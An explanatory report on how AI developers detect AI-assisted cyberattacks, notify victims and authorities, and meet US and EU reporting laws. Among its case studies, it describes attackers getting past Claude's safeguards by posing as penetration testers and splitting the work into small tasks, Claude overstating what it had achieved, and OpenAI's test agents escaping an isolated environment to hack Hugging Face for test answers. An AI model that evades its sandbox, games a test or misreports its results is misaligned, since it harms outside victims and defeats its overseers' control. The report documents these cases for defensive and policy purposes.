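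The first lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly. The February extension was also retroactive to the original expiry date, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. But a company that shared indicators in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would extend the law retroactively. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse.

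After a lapse, the Stored Communications Act would still let an AI developer give an attacker's internet address to another AI company, but the developer would need an exception to give the same address to CISA. A developer should ask its lawyers now which exception it would use, and write the answer into its procedure.

### The November 2025 espionage case

The best-documented case of an AI developer referring a cyberattack to the authorities began in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful of them, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

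| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The first confirmed attack activity takes place, less than two weeks before detection |
| Mid-September | An automated system flags the activity and investigators begin work |
| The next ten days | Anthropic bans accounts as it finds them, notifies affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinates with authorities |
| 13 November | Anthropic publishes its report |
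| 26 November | A House committee asks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify |
| 2 December | Two senators ask which agencies responded, and when Anthropic told them |
| 17 December | Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testifies |

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that detection took so long because the attackers had hidden their location behind a private network, divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless, and told Claude they were testing a client's defences. They also spread the tasks across many accounts, so a reviewer looking at one account would have seen little wrong.

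Anthropic banned accounts, warned targets and spoke to the authorities during the same ten days, while it was still investigating. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's description of its usual process, puts bans after investigation and attribution, and sharing at the end, "when relevant". Overlapping these steps is better when an attack is under way, because a victim can start changing passwords before anyone has worked out which government is responsible.

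Much less is publicly known about the hand-over itself. Anthropic has not named the authorities or said when it first contacted them. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) asked the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cyber policy, to provide both details by 9 January 2026. No answer appears in the public record.

At the hearing, one member asked Graham which part of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for its help. Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. He also could not say what CISA learns about misuse of AI tools. These answers are only weak evidence that contact was poor, because Graham's team tests models and a different team investigates misuse. But he asked for stronger channels between AI developers and the government, modelled on those critical infrastructure companies already use.

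Graham also testified that Anthropic had taken steps to share technical indicators with partners, including other leading AI developers with which it had threat-sharing agreements. The public report contained no such indicators, so a company without an agreement could learn from it how the attack worked but could not use it to search its own systems for the same servers or files.

### State spies and criminals

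Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attacks by a Russian-speaking operator and by a group of criminals. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole drone technology and diplomatic email. Anthropic said its findings were consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays.

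| Operation | Recipients that Anthropic mentioned | Indicators in the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Authorities, industry partners and affected organisations | None |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Authorities and industry partners, "where appropriate" | Yes |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Government authorities, industry partners and victims | Yes |

Anthropic specifically mentioned contacting victims in the criminal case, but in the Russian case it gave only the general statement it makes about all its cyber cases. It may have warned the Ukrainian targets without saying so, because a company has good reasons to say less about espionage. The victims may be governments that don't want to reveal a breach, and details about who received a warning could help the spies.

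What the recipients can do depends on who is behind the attack. Police have some chance of arresting criminals or seizing their servers, and a victim facing extortion needs help within hours. Russian intelligence officers are unlikely to be arrested, so a report on them is mainly useful for warning the targets and helping intelligence agencies understand the operation. The NSA and allied governments therefore matter more in those cases.

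However, a developer often can't tell at first which type it is dealing with. Anthropic's investigators found that they can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication who is behind it, because AI lets lone criminals run operations that once needed a skilled team. So the first report should go to the FBI and CISA either way, and the developer can add other recipients once it knows more.

Other companies may also have information about the attack. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own findings on how the Russian operator infected people's computers through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic could see how the operator built and ran his tools with Claude, but it had no general view of the victims' computers.

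### Whether to ban at once or keep watching

Once a developer has found an attacker's account, it can ban him immediately or keep watching, which can reveal his other accounts, his targets and the servers he uses. If Anthropic had banned only the first account it found in September 2025, the operators could have carried on through their other accounts. Attackers may also return after a ban, as the virus researchers in Anthropic's biological cases did.

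The argument for an immediate ban is that cyberattacks can move fast. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A developer that watches an attack like this for a day keeps supplying the tool used to carry it out, and victims who later learn of the delay may sue.

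If an attacker breaks into one new organisation every eight hours, and investigators want another 24 hours to find his remaining accounts, he will probably break into three more organisations while they wait. Waiting is worthwhile only if it lets the developer protect more than three organisations that it would otherwise have failed to help. Waiting does much less harm if the attacker is still writing tools and has not chosen a target.

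The developer can also take a course between these two by saving the evidence, blocking the agent from connecting to a victim's network, and leaving the account open while it traces the others. The attacker may become suspicious, or he may blame the failed connection on an ordinary fault. This works best if it lasts only a few hours and the ban has a fixed deadline.

The FBI may ask a developer to leave an account open. The developer should involve a lawyer before agreeing, because a court could treat a company that collects messages at the FBI's request as an agent of the government. The FBI might then need a warrant or wiretap order for what the company collects. The developer should also keep the right to ban the account if the attacker reaches a new victim.

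Sometimes the account used in an attack belongs to a victim. ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, and ran attacks with them. They used one key for about three weeks. The developer should then cancel the key and warn the customer, rather than report the customer to the FBI as the attacker.

Here is how Larkfield AI, the fictional company from the earlier examples, might handle an intrusion. At 2 p.m. its system flags a user whose coding agent is copying files from a freight company in Ohio and probing the network of a factory in Germany.

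| Time | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Save the account records and block the agent from reaching either network | It stops the theft without announcing a ban |
| 2:40 p.m. | Phone the FBI, describe the attack and give a case number for a warrant | Nobody's life is in danger, so Larkfield holds back the user's messages |
| 2:50 p.m. | Send the indicators through CISA's system, without employees' names | CISA can warn others, and the 2015 Act protects the sharing |
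| 3 p.m. | Warn the freight company | It may still have an intruder in its network |
| 3:30 p.m. | Give Germany's response team the attacker's internet addresses | It can contact the factory |
| 8 p.m. | Ban every linked account found so far | The deadline applies even if the search is unfinished |

### When the attacker has found an unknown flaw

A banned attacker keeps what he has already learned. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who used Claude to search for flaws in security software. They found several previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies install to detect intruders, and confirmed them in their own laboratory. In a separate search of network equipment, they found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. They also tried to break into the same types of equipment at several government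 organisations.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch the group if it returned. Anthropic did not mention telling the maker of the security product, though it may have done so as part of its general sharing with industry partners. If nobody told the maker, the product's users would still be exposed, because the group could use the flaws without Claude.

A developer that learns of a software flaw should tell the software's maker directly. Large software companies usually publish a security contact, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help when a maker doesn't reply. Telling an intelligence agency instead is not enough, because the US government sometimes keeps a flaw secret so that its own agencies can exploit it. It does this after weighing that benefit against the risk to everyone who uses the product.

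The 2015 Act's definition of an indicator also includes security flaws and methods of exploiting them, so a developer can pass on what it learned from the attacker's session as long as it removes unrelated personal information. It should send the full technical details only to the maker's security team, over an encrypted channel. CISA needs to know which product is at risk and whether attackers are already using the flaw. Other companies can receive the attacker's server addresses, but they should not get working attack code before a fix exists.

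The maker also needs to know how urgent the problem is. Researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but Google's policy allows only seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A developer that has watched someone build a working attack should say so in its first message.

Once the maker confirms a flaw, the flaw normally receives a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, so that defenders everywhere can refer to the same problem. CISA funds the programme, which nearly lost its contract in April 2025. Lawmakers planned to write the agency's role into law, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

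Customers then have to install the fix, and many are slow. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Mozilla, told the December 2025 hearing that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Attackers can begin exploiting a known flaw on a large scale in a median of five days. Until customers install the fix, the developer can help by sending CISA any new server addresses the group uses.

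## Telling the victims of a cyberattack

A developer that finds an attacker using its service may know about the break-in before the victim does. Police can take months to identify a hacker, but a victim company that learns which login was stolen can often cancel it within minutes. The developer should therefore notify the victim before the investigation ends, and in fast-moving cases it should do so even at night.

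### What a next-day warning would miss

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took about three hours to get from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A token is a digital pass that lets its holder into an account without a password. The affiliate that copied 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours had also broken into a software supplier. Anthropic says the affiliate used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of the supplier's customers.

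Suppose attackers like these break in at 4 p.m. on a Tuesday and the AI developer notices at 5 p.m. The table shows what the attackers would have achieved by the time a warning arrived. It assumes they copy tokens at a steady rate, which real attackers may not do.

| When the warning arrives | Time since the break-in | Three-hour takeover | Token sets already copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | 2 hours | An hour from completion | About 120 |
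| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | 17 hours | Finished 14 hours ago | About 1,050 |
| Monday, 9 a.m., after a Friday break-in | 65 hours | Finished 62 hours ago | All 2,100 |

The Monday warning would still help, because the victims could cancel tokens that the thieves had not yet used and prepare for an extortion demand. But it would come 31 hours after the copying finished. The person on duty at the developer therefore needs the authority to phone a victim at night or on a weekend without first finding an executive to approve it.

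### From the attacker's traffic to a phone call

An AI developer sees an intrusion from the attacker's side, so it has to work out whose network he is in from his commands and the files he has stolen. Website names, staff email addresses and the names of internal servers are good clues. An internet address may lead only to the cloud company that rents out the server, but that company can identify its customer. *Improving Private Sector Cyber Victim Notification and Support*, which Knake wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says that companies often do not know who the victims really are and may have a single email address for them.

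An attacker can also use a stolen AI key, which makes them look like the customer who owns it. One French-speaking hacktivist rotated stolen keys to blend in with their owners' normal traffic. In a case like this, the developer has at least two victims to warn: the organisation under attack and the owner of the key.

Next, reviewers need to judge how far the attacker got, because that determines how urgent the warning is.

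| What the evidence shows | What to tell the organisation | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| He scanned its network | Which system he looked at and how to secure it | Within a day or two, in a batch if there are many targets |
| He tried a stolen login, with no sign that it worked | Which login to cancel | The same day |
| He ran commands or copied files inside the network | How he got in and how to remove him | Immediately, by phone |
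| He took its data from a supplier | Which supplier, and what kind of data | Immediately if the data includes working logins |

The best evidence of a break-in comes from the victim's systems, such as a server's response or a file that the attacker downloaded. An AI agent's report of its own success is weaker evidence. In the 2025 espionage case, for example, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work. If the reviewers can't tell whether the attacker got in, they should say so in the warning and let the organisation check its logs.

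The developer then has to find someone who can act. Many organisations publish a security contact in a file called security.txt on their website, and the public registration record for its web address may list a technical contact. If neither works, the developer can phone the organisation's main number and ask for whoever handles security emergencies. At a school or small charity, that may be an outside contractor.

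Companies pay bug bounties to people who report software flaws, but the inbox for those reports is a poor place to send an urgent warning. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. He also appeared to search bounty submissions for information he could use in attacks.

Even if a warning reaches the right person, they may not believe it. Joyce (2025) wrote in *Cyber Victim Notification Working Group* that many recipients cannot tell a real alert from a phishing message, and that some who can tell don't know how to respond. A developer can make its warning easier to trust by asking the recipient to call back on a number from the developer's official website. The warning can also mention something a random scammer wouldn't know, such as the name of an internal server. It should never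 ask for a password or payment, and it should leave out links and attachments.

Phoning also avoids the victim's email, which an attacker inside the network may be reading. The Russian operator in Anthropic's report copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. A developer that has to leave a message should say only that it has an urgent security matter to discuss.

Once the victim is listening, the developer should explain what to do first. Changing a password may not be enough. The ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys and logins inside their victims' systems so they could get back in after the victims replaced the stolen ones. The victim therefore needs to end every open session and look for accounts and keys created after the break-in. It should also check its backups before restoring them. The French-speaking hacktivist tampered with one victim's backups so that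 restoring them would reinfect the system.

Here is how Larkfield AI, the fictional developer that caught an intruder copying files from a freight company in Ohio, might make its call:

> This is Priya Raman at Larkfield AI, case 0631. Please confirm who I am by calling me back through the number on our website. Between 1:10 and 2:20 this afternoon, someone used our coding service to copy files from your server DISPATCH-02. He logged in with an account called "routing". We have stopped him from reaching you through our service, but he may have another way in. Please disable that account and end all its open sessions, then look for any accounts or keys created since 1 p.m. Keep your logs, and check your backups before you restore anything. He may be able to read your email and company chat, so please discuss this by phone. We do not know yet whether he reached other servers. The FBI and CISA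 have our report under the same case number. I will call again at 5 p.m. to check your progress and tell you what else we have found.

Raman describes the attack without reading out the attacker's messages, which the Stored Communications Act may protect. The 5 p.m. call matters because a receptionist could forget to pass the message on, or the victim could disable one account and assume the problem is over. If nobody answers, Larkfield should try a second contact and ask CISA to try as well.

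### Who should tell a supplier's customers

When an attacker breaks into a software supplier, the supplier is usually best placed to warn its customers. It knows who they are, how to reach them and what data it stores for each, and it can write to all of them at once. If one employee of an AI developer instead phoned 200 customers for ten minutes each, the calls would take more than 33 hours, about as long as the attackers needed to copy the 2,100 sets of tokens. In an attack on another supplier, the intruder took data from thousands of customers, too many for any developer to realistically phone.

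But the supplier may want to keep the theft from its customers. The ShinyHunters affiliates often threatened to leak or sell all of the customers' data unless the supplier paid, and a supplier in that position may hope that paying will keep the theft private. The developer should therefore ask when the supplier will warn its customers, and say that it will contact them itself if the supplier hasn't warned them by then.

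Customers whose stolen logins still work shouldn't have to wait for the supplier to warn them. The 2,100 sets of tokens were for Microsoft's business login service, so one call to Microsoft could have led to warnings for all 40 or so organisations. Microsoft might also have been able to cancel the tokens. At the same time, the developer could phone the most exposed organisations, such as a hospital.

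A warning to a customer needs to name the supplier whose access the attacker is using. Without the name, the customer might search its own network, find nothing wrong and conclude that the warning was a mistake, while the attacker kept using that access. The warning doesn't need to name the supplier's other customers.

Anthropic did not say how soon it contacted the ShinyHunters affiliates' victims, or whether the victims it contacted included the supplier's 200 customers.

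### Direct warnings and warnings through government

In late 2022 CISA began warning organisations that criminals had entered their networks and were preparing to use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security researchers, internet infrastructure companies and other firms send CISA tips, and its field staff then contact the victims. CISA contacts victims abroad through their national response team. Romans explained in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* that criminals often wait hours or days between breaking in and locking or stealing files, which leaves time for a warning.

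| Period | Warnings sent |
|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 1,200, of which CISA shared 294 with 27 partner countries |
| 2024, up to November | 2,131 |
| Late 2022 to August 2025 | More than 4,300 |

The annual figures come from Cybersecurity Dive's reports on CISA's yearly reviews, and the August 2025 total is the latest available. Subtracting the first two rows from the third leaves roughly 970 warnings, most of which CISA must have sent between December 2024 and August 2025. That is about 120 a month, down from about 190 a month in 2024. The drop is approximate because the totals are rounded.

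CISA can warn a victim in less than an hour and sends most warnings on the day it receives the tip, according to DeGrazia in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*. Some ransomware groups gain control of a network's accounts within eight or nine minutes, so even a fast warning may come too late to prevent that, but it can still arrive before they lock the files.

CISA estimates that its warnings prevented $9 billion in damage, or about $2 million per warning. The estimate depends on what the criminals would have done without the warnings, which nobody can observe. Better evidence comes from the programme's first months, when CISA confirmed that many of the first 60 or so organisations it warned had removed the intruders in time.

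Organisations sometimes suspect that CISA's warnings are scams too, but a government agency is easier to check than an unfamiliar AI company. In a related programme that warns organisations about vulnerable systems, recipients can email CISA to verify the sender. Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023) reported that these warnings give the device's make and model, its internet address, how CISA found the problem and how to fix it. An AI developer could include the same details when it warns an organisation that an attacker has scanned its network.

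The ransomware programme's weakness was its dependence on one person. David Stern, the only CISA employee sending the warnings, resigned on 19 December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security told him to move to another agency or leave, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CISA said the programme was still running, and one source said the agency was preparing several people to take over. Others doubted that the researchers who sent tips to Stern would trust his successors as much. In October 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as still recovering from its staff cuts.

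Large email and cloud providers usually warn their customers directly. Google has shown Gmail users warnings about government-backed attackers since 2012, and Microsoft said in 2019 that it had notified nearly 10,000 customers in the previous year of attacks by foreign states. These companies can display a warning inside the customer's account, which is harder to fake than an email. But in 2024, Microsoft emailed customers to tell them that Russian hackers had stolen their correspondence from the company, and security experts complained that the messages looked like phishing.

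*A Roadmap for Improving Cyber Victim Notification* (Knake, 2025) describes a more ambitious proposal from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major attacks. The board wanted cloud providers to work with phone makers on alerts that would appear on victims' devices, similar to AMBER alerts about abducted children. According to Schneier's *A Cyberattack Victim Notification Framework*, the institute's report also called for shared "middleware" to carry private warnings across several companies' platforms, and for more help after a warning arrives. If companies built that system, an AI developer could use it to warn people who have never been its customers.

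| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call from the developer | Fast, and the developer can answer questions | The victim may not know or trust the company | An intruder is inside the network now |
| CISA | Victims can check who is calling, and field staff can help | Few staff | A US victim doesn't answer, or there are many victims |
| National response team | Knows the country's organisations and language | Speed varies by country | Victims are abroad |
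| Cloud or email provider | Can show a warning inside the account | Reaches only its own customers | The attacker has stolen logins to its service |

During a live intrusion in the United States, the developer should phone the victim and CISA within minutes of each other. The victim may get a duplicate warning, but if the developer and CISA each assume that the other has called, the victim may hear nothing.

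### When the developer's own agents are the intruder

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out of this environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of source code.

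| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software store, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, having contained it and reported it to law enforcement |
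| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own research network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and contacts the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged it. Its staff closed the flaw and replaced the stolen logins. They could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI read the announcement and asked whether its own data was safe, without realising that its agents were the attackers.

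The two companies worked out the connection on 20 July. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. OpenAI's technical report gives this account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a matching timeline, compiled from a company presentation.

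The first announcement, by OpenAI (2026), was less clear about who had found what. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did find agents attacking OpenAI's own network, but only three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI's warning to Hugging Face identified who was responsible, but it came a week after the intrusion had ended, too late to limit the damage.

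Outsiders can't fully check how OpenAI and Hugging Face contacted each other. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period ended before the two companies had spoken about the incident.

After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that his company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). Victims with that suspicion need someone to ask, so AI developers could publish a contact where victims can send server names and internet addresses, and staff it with people who can check them against the company's own tests and its customers' accounts.

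Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI promised to notify the owners of those services. Notifying a service does not by itself notify the customer whose account the agents used. Modal, a cloud company, said that its platform was secure, but its technology chief confirmed that the agents had hacked one of its customers (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). As with the software supplier's customers, the developer should ask the service to confirm that it has passed the warning on.

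When a developer's own agents carry out an attack, the developer can do more for the victim than if a customer were responsible. It can stop the attack itself, and it can hand over complete logs because they contain no customer's private messages. It could also help the investigation by offering the victim's security team fuller use of its models in its first call. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams fuller use of OpenAI's models.

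However, such a developer has a motive to delay the warning, because it is an admission that may lead to lawsuits. OpenAI now plans to specify who decides about pausing tests, isolating systems and coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate". That qualification leaves a lot of discretion. A firmer rule would let the security team warn any outside organisation as soon as it finds that organisation's logins in an agent's files, without approval from the researchers running the test.

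OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, staff had seen agents misbehaving in May, June and early July, and the tests still went ahead.

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve its records, including any about when and how it discovered the intrusion and which other accounts its agents had used. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests of this type until it had shown it could run them safely.

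Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI later that month (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general announced a subpoena on 1 October (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Delaware's justice department had opened an investigation by early November, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The department had approved OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure a year earlier.

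In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to provide internal communications and explain its leaders' decisions. He complained that the outside reviewers had seen too little of what led to the attack and what followed it (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI responded to both by pointing to its investigation and published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

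The attorneys general and Hawley asked when OpenAI learned of the attack and what it decided to do. A developer can prepare for such questions by recording the time of each alert, decision and call as it happens, including any decision not to warn someone.

### When a delay is justified

Investigators may ask a developer to delay warning a victim while they trace the attacker. A delay, like leaving the attacker's account open, is much harder to defend once he is copying the victim's files. The victim's logs could also be lost in the meantime, and they may be the evidence investigators need most. The developer should ask for the request in writing, with a reason and an end time, and check it against any legal deadline for reporting the incident.

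When a developer is unsure who the victim is, it is usually better to call promptly and word the call carefully than to wait. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before it knew that its own agents had caused the break-in, and it got the missing evidence from that conversation. If a server could belong to either of two companies, the developer can ask each whether it recognises the server's name, without mentioning the other company. The wrong company may lose an hour checking its records, but waiting is riskier because the victim could lose control of its cloud systems in three hours.

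An attacker who realises that the victim knows about him might delete evidence, lock files early or switch to another way in. The victim may therefore need a few hours to find all the accounts the attacker is using and close them at the same time. Google similarly sends its warnings about government-backed attackers in batches, so that the attackers can't work out how it detected them. But those warnings generally mean that someone has targeted a user, not that the attack has succeeded, so waiting does less harm than it would during a theft. Once an AI developer has banned the attacker's accounts, he knows that someone has found him, so fear of alarming him is no longer a good reason to delay telling the victim.

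## Which reports the law requires

A developer that finds a user planning an attack usually has no duty under US law to tell anyone. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but lawmakers wrote those laws for failures of the AI model itself and for disasters that have already happened. The European Union requires some companies to report threats to life before they are carried out, though it's unclear whether that duty covers chatbots.

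The last column of the table gives the answer for a user who is planning an attack but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Report required before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services. If life is in imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
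| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services. If life is in imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | A reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General, plus police or public safety agencies if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Almost certainly not |
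| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities in the EU country concerned | Promptly | Yes, if the chatbot is a "hosting service" |

### California

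SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
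- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

Only the deception rule can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it concerns what a model does, not what a user plans.

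The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The model must be likely to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

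SB 53 would therefore not have required OpenAI to report anything when it banned the Tumbler Ridge account. It probably would not have required a report after the shooting either, because the attacker used guns and killed or injured fewer than 50 people. A user getting expert help with a biological weapon is much closer to what lawmakers had in mind, but even then the developer has no incident to report until the weapon causes harm.

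The 24-hour rule covers an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but only if the risk comes from a critical safety incident. Suppose an AI agent has escaped its developer's control, injured patients by shutting down a hospital's equipment, and is still running. The developer would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill described that authority as law enforcement, but the enacted text also allows a public safety agency and leaves the choice to the developer.

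The state's reporting form would do little to help police investigate a suspect. It must ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the form to ask for a suspect's name or location, or who is in danger. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the federal government or to other state agencies, but it has no deadline for doing so.

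The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits SB 53 better than any user's plan does. Nobody was injured, so it was a critical safety incident only if the agents deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls and their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California's law does. The main difference is how soon the developer must report. In New York, it has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, if that is earlier. It therefore can't wait for its investigation to finish, but it doesn't have to report until it believes that the incident has already happened.

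The bill New York legislators first passed would also have required companies to report when they believed a threat was imminent, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). That requirement might have covered some cases before anyone was hurt, but the governor and legislators left it out of the final agreement. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

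The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also makes developers report critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws, so it very likely leaves out users' plans as well. A developer has 72 hours to notify both the state emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* adds that if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline falls to 24 hours and the developer may also have to report to police or public safety agencies.

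A developer that operates in all three states should plan around the shortest deadline. If it learns of an incident at 5 p.m. on a Friday, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 5 p.m. on Monday, and its report to California is due 12 days later. If lives are in danger, it must notify a suitable authority by 5 p.m. on Saturday. Someone who can approve the report therefore has to be on duty at weekends.

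### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of harm. These include death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property or the environment. Article 55 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but this group doesn't normally include general chatbots.

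The word "indirectly" makes the European duty broader than California's after an attack. If a chatbot helped someone plan a shooting in France that killed one person, its developer might have to report the death, whereas California's definition covers only much larger disasters. But the AI Act requires the harm to have happened, so a user's plan is not a serious incident, even a detailed one.

The AI Office is also the wrong place to report an urgent threat, because it supervises AI companies and has no officers to send to someone's home.

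### Whether Europe's threat-to-life duty covers chatbots

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is much closer to a duty to report dangerous users. It applies when a hosting company learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons" has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The company must promptly tell the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has.

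Suppose a man in Lyon tells a chatbot that he is going to shoot people at his former workplace in Madrid, but gives no date. If Article 18 applies, the developer must report him once it suspects he is likely to commit the crime. France and Spain both count as countries concerned, because the suspect is in France and the expected victims are in Spain. If the developer can't tell which EU country is concerned, it can report to the police where it is established, to Europol, or to both.

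Article 18 sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" risk, because it doesn't mention imminence. A developer that applies OpenAI's test everywhere could break European law by closing a case it considers serious but not urgent.

It is unclear whether a chatbot company provides a "hosting service", which the Act defines as storing, at users' request, information that they provide. The company stores messages and uploaded files so that users can return to them later, which looks like hosting. The messages don't have to be public, since private cloud storage counts too. A developer could argue that people use a chatbot to get answers and that storing the conversation is incidental. It could also argue that the answers come from its own model, not from the user.

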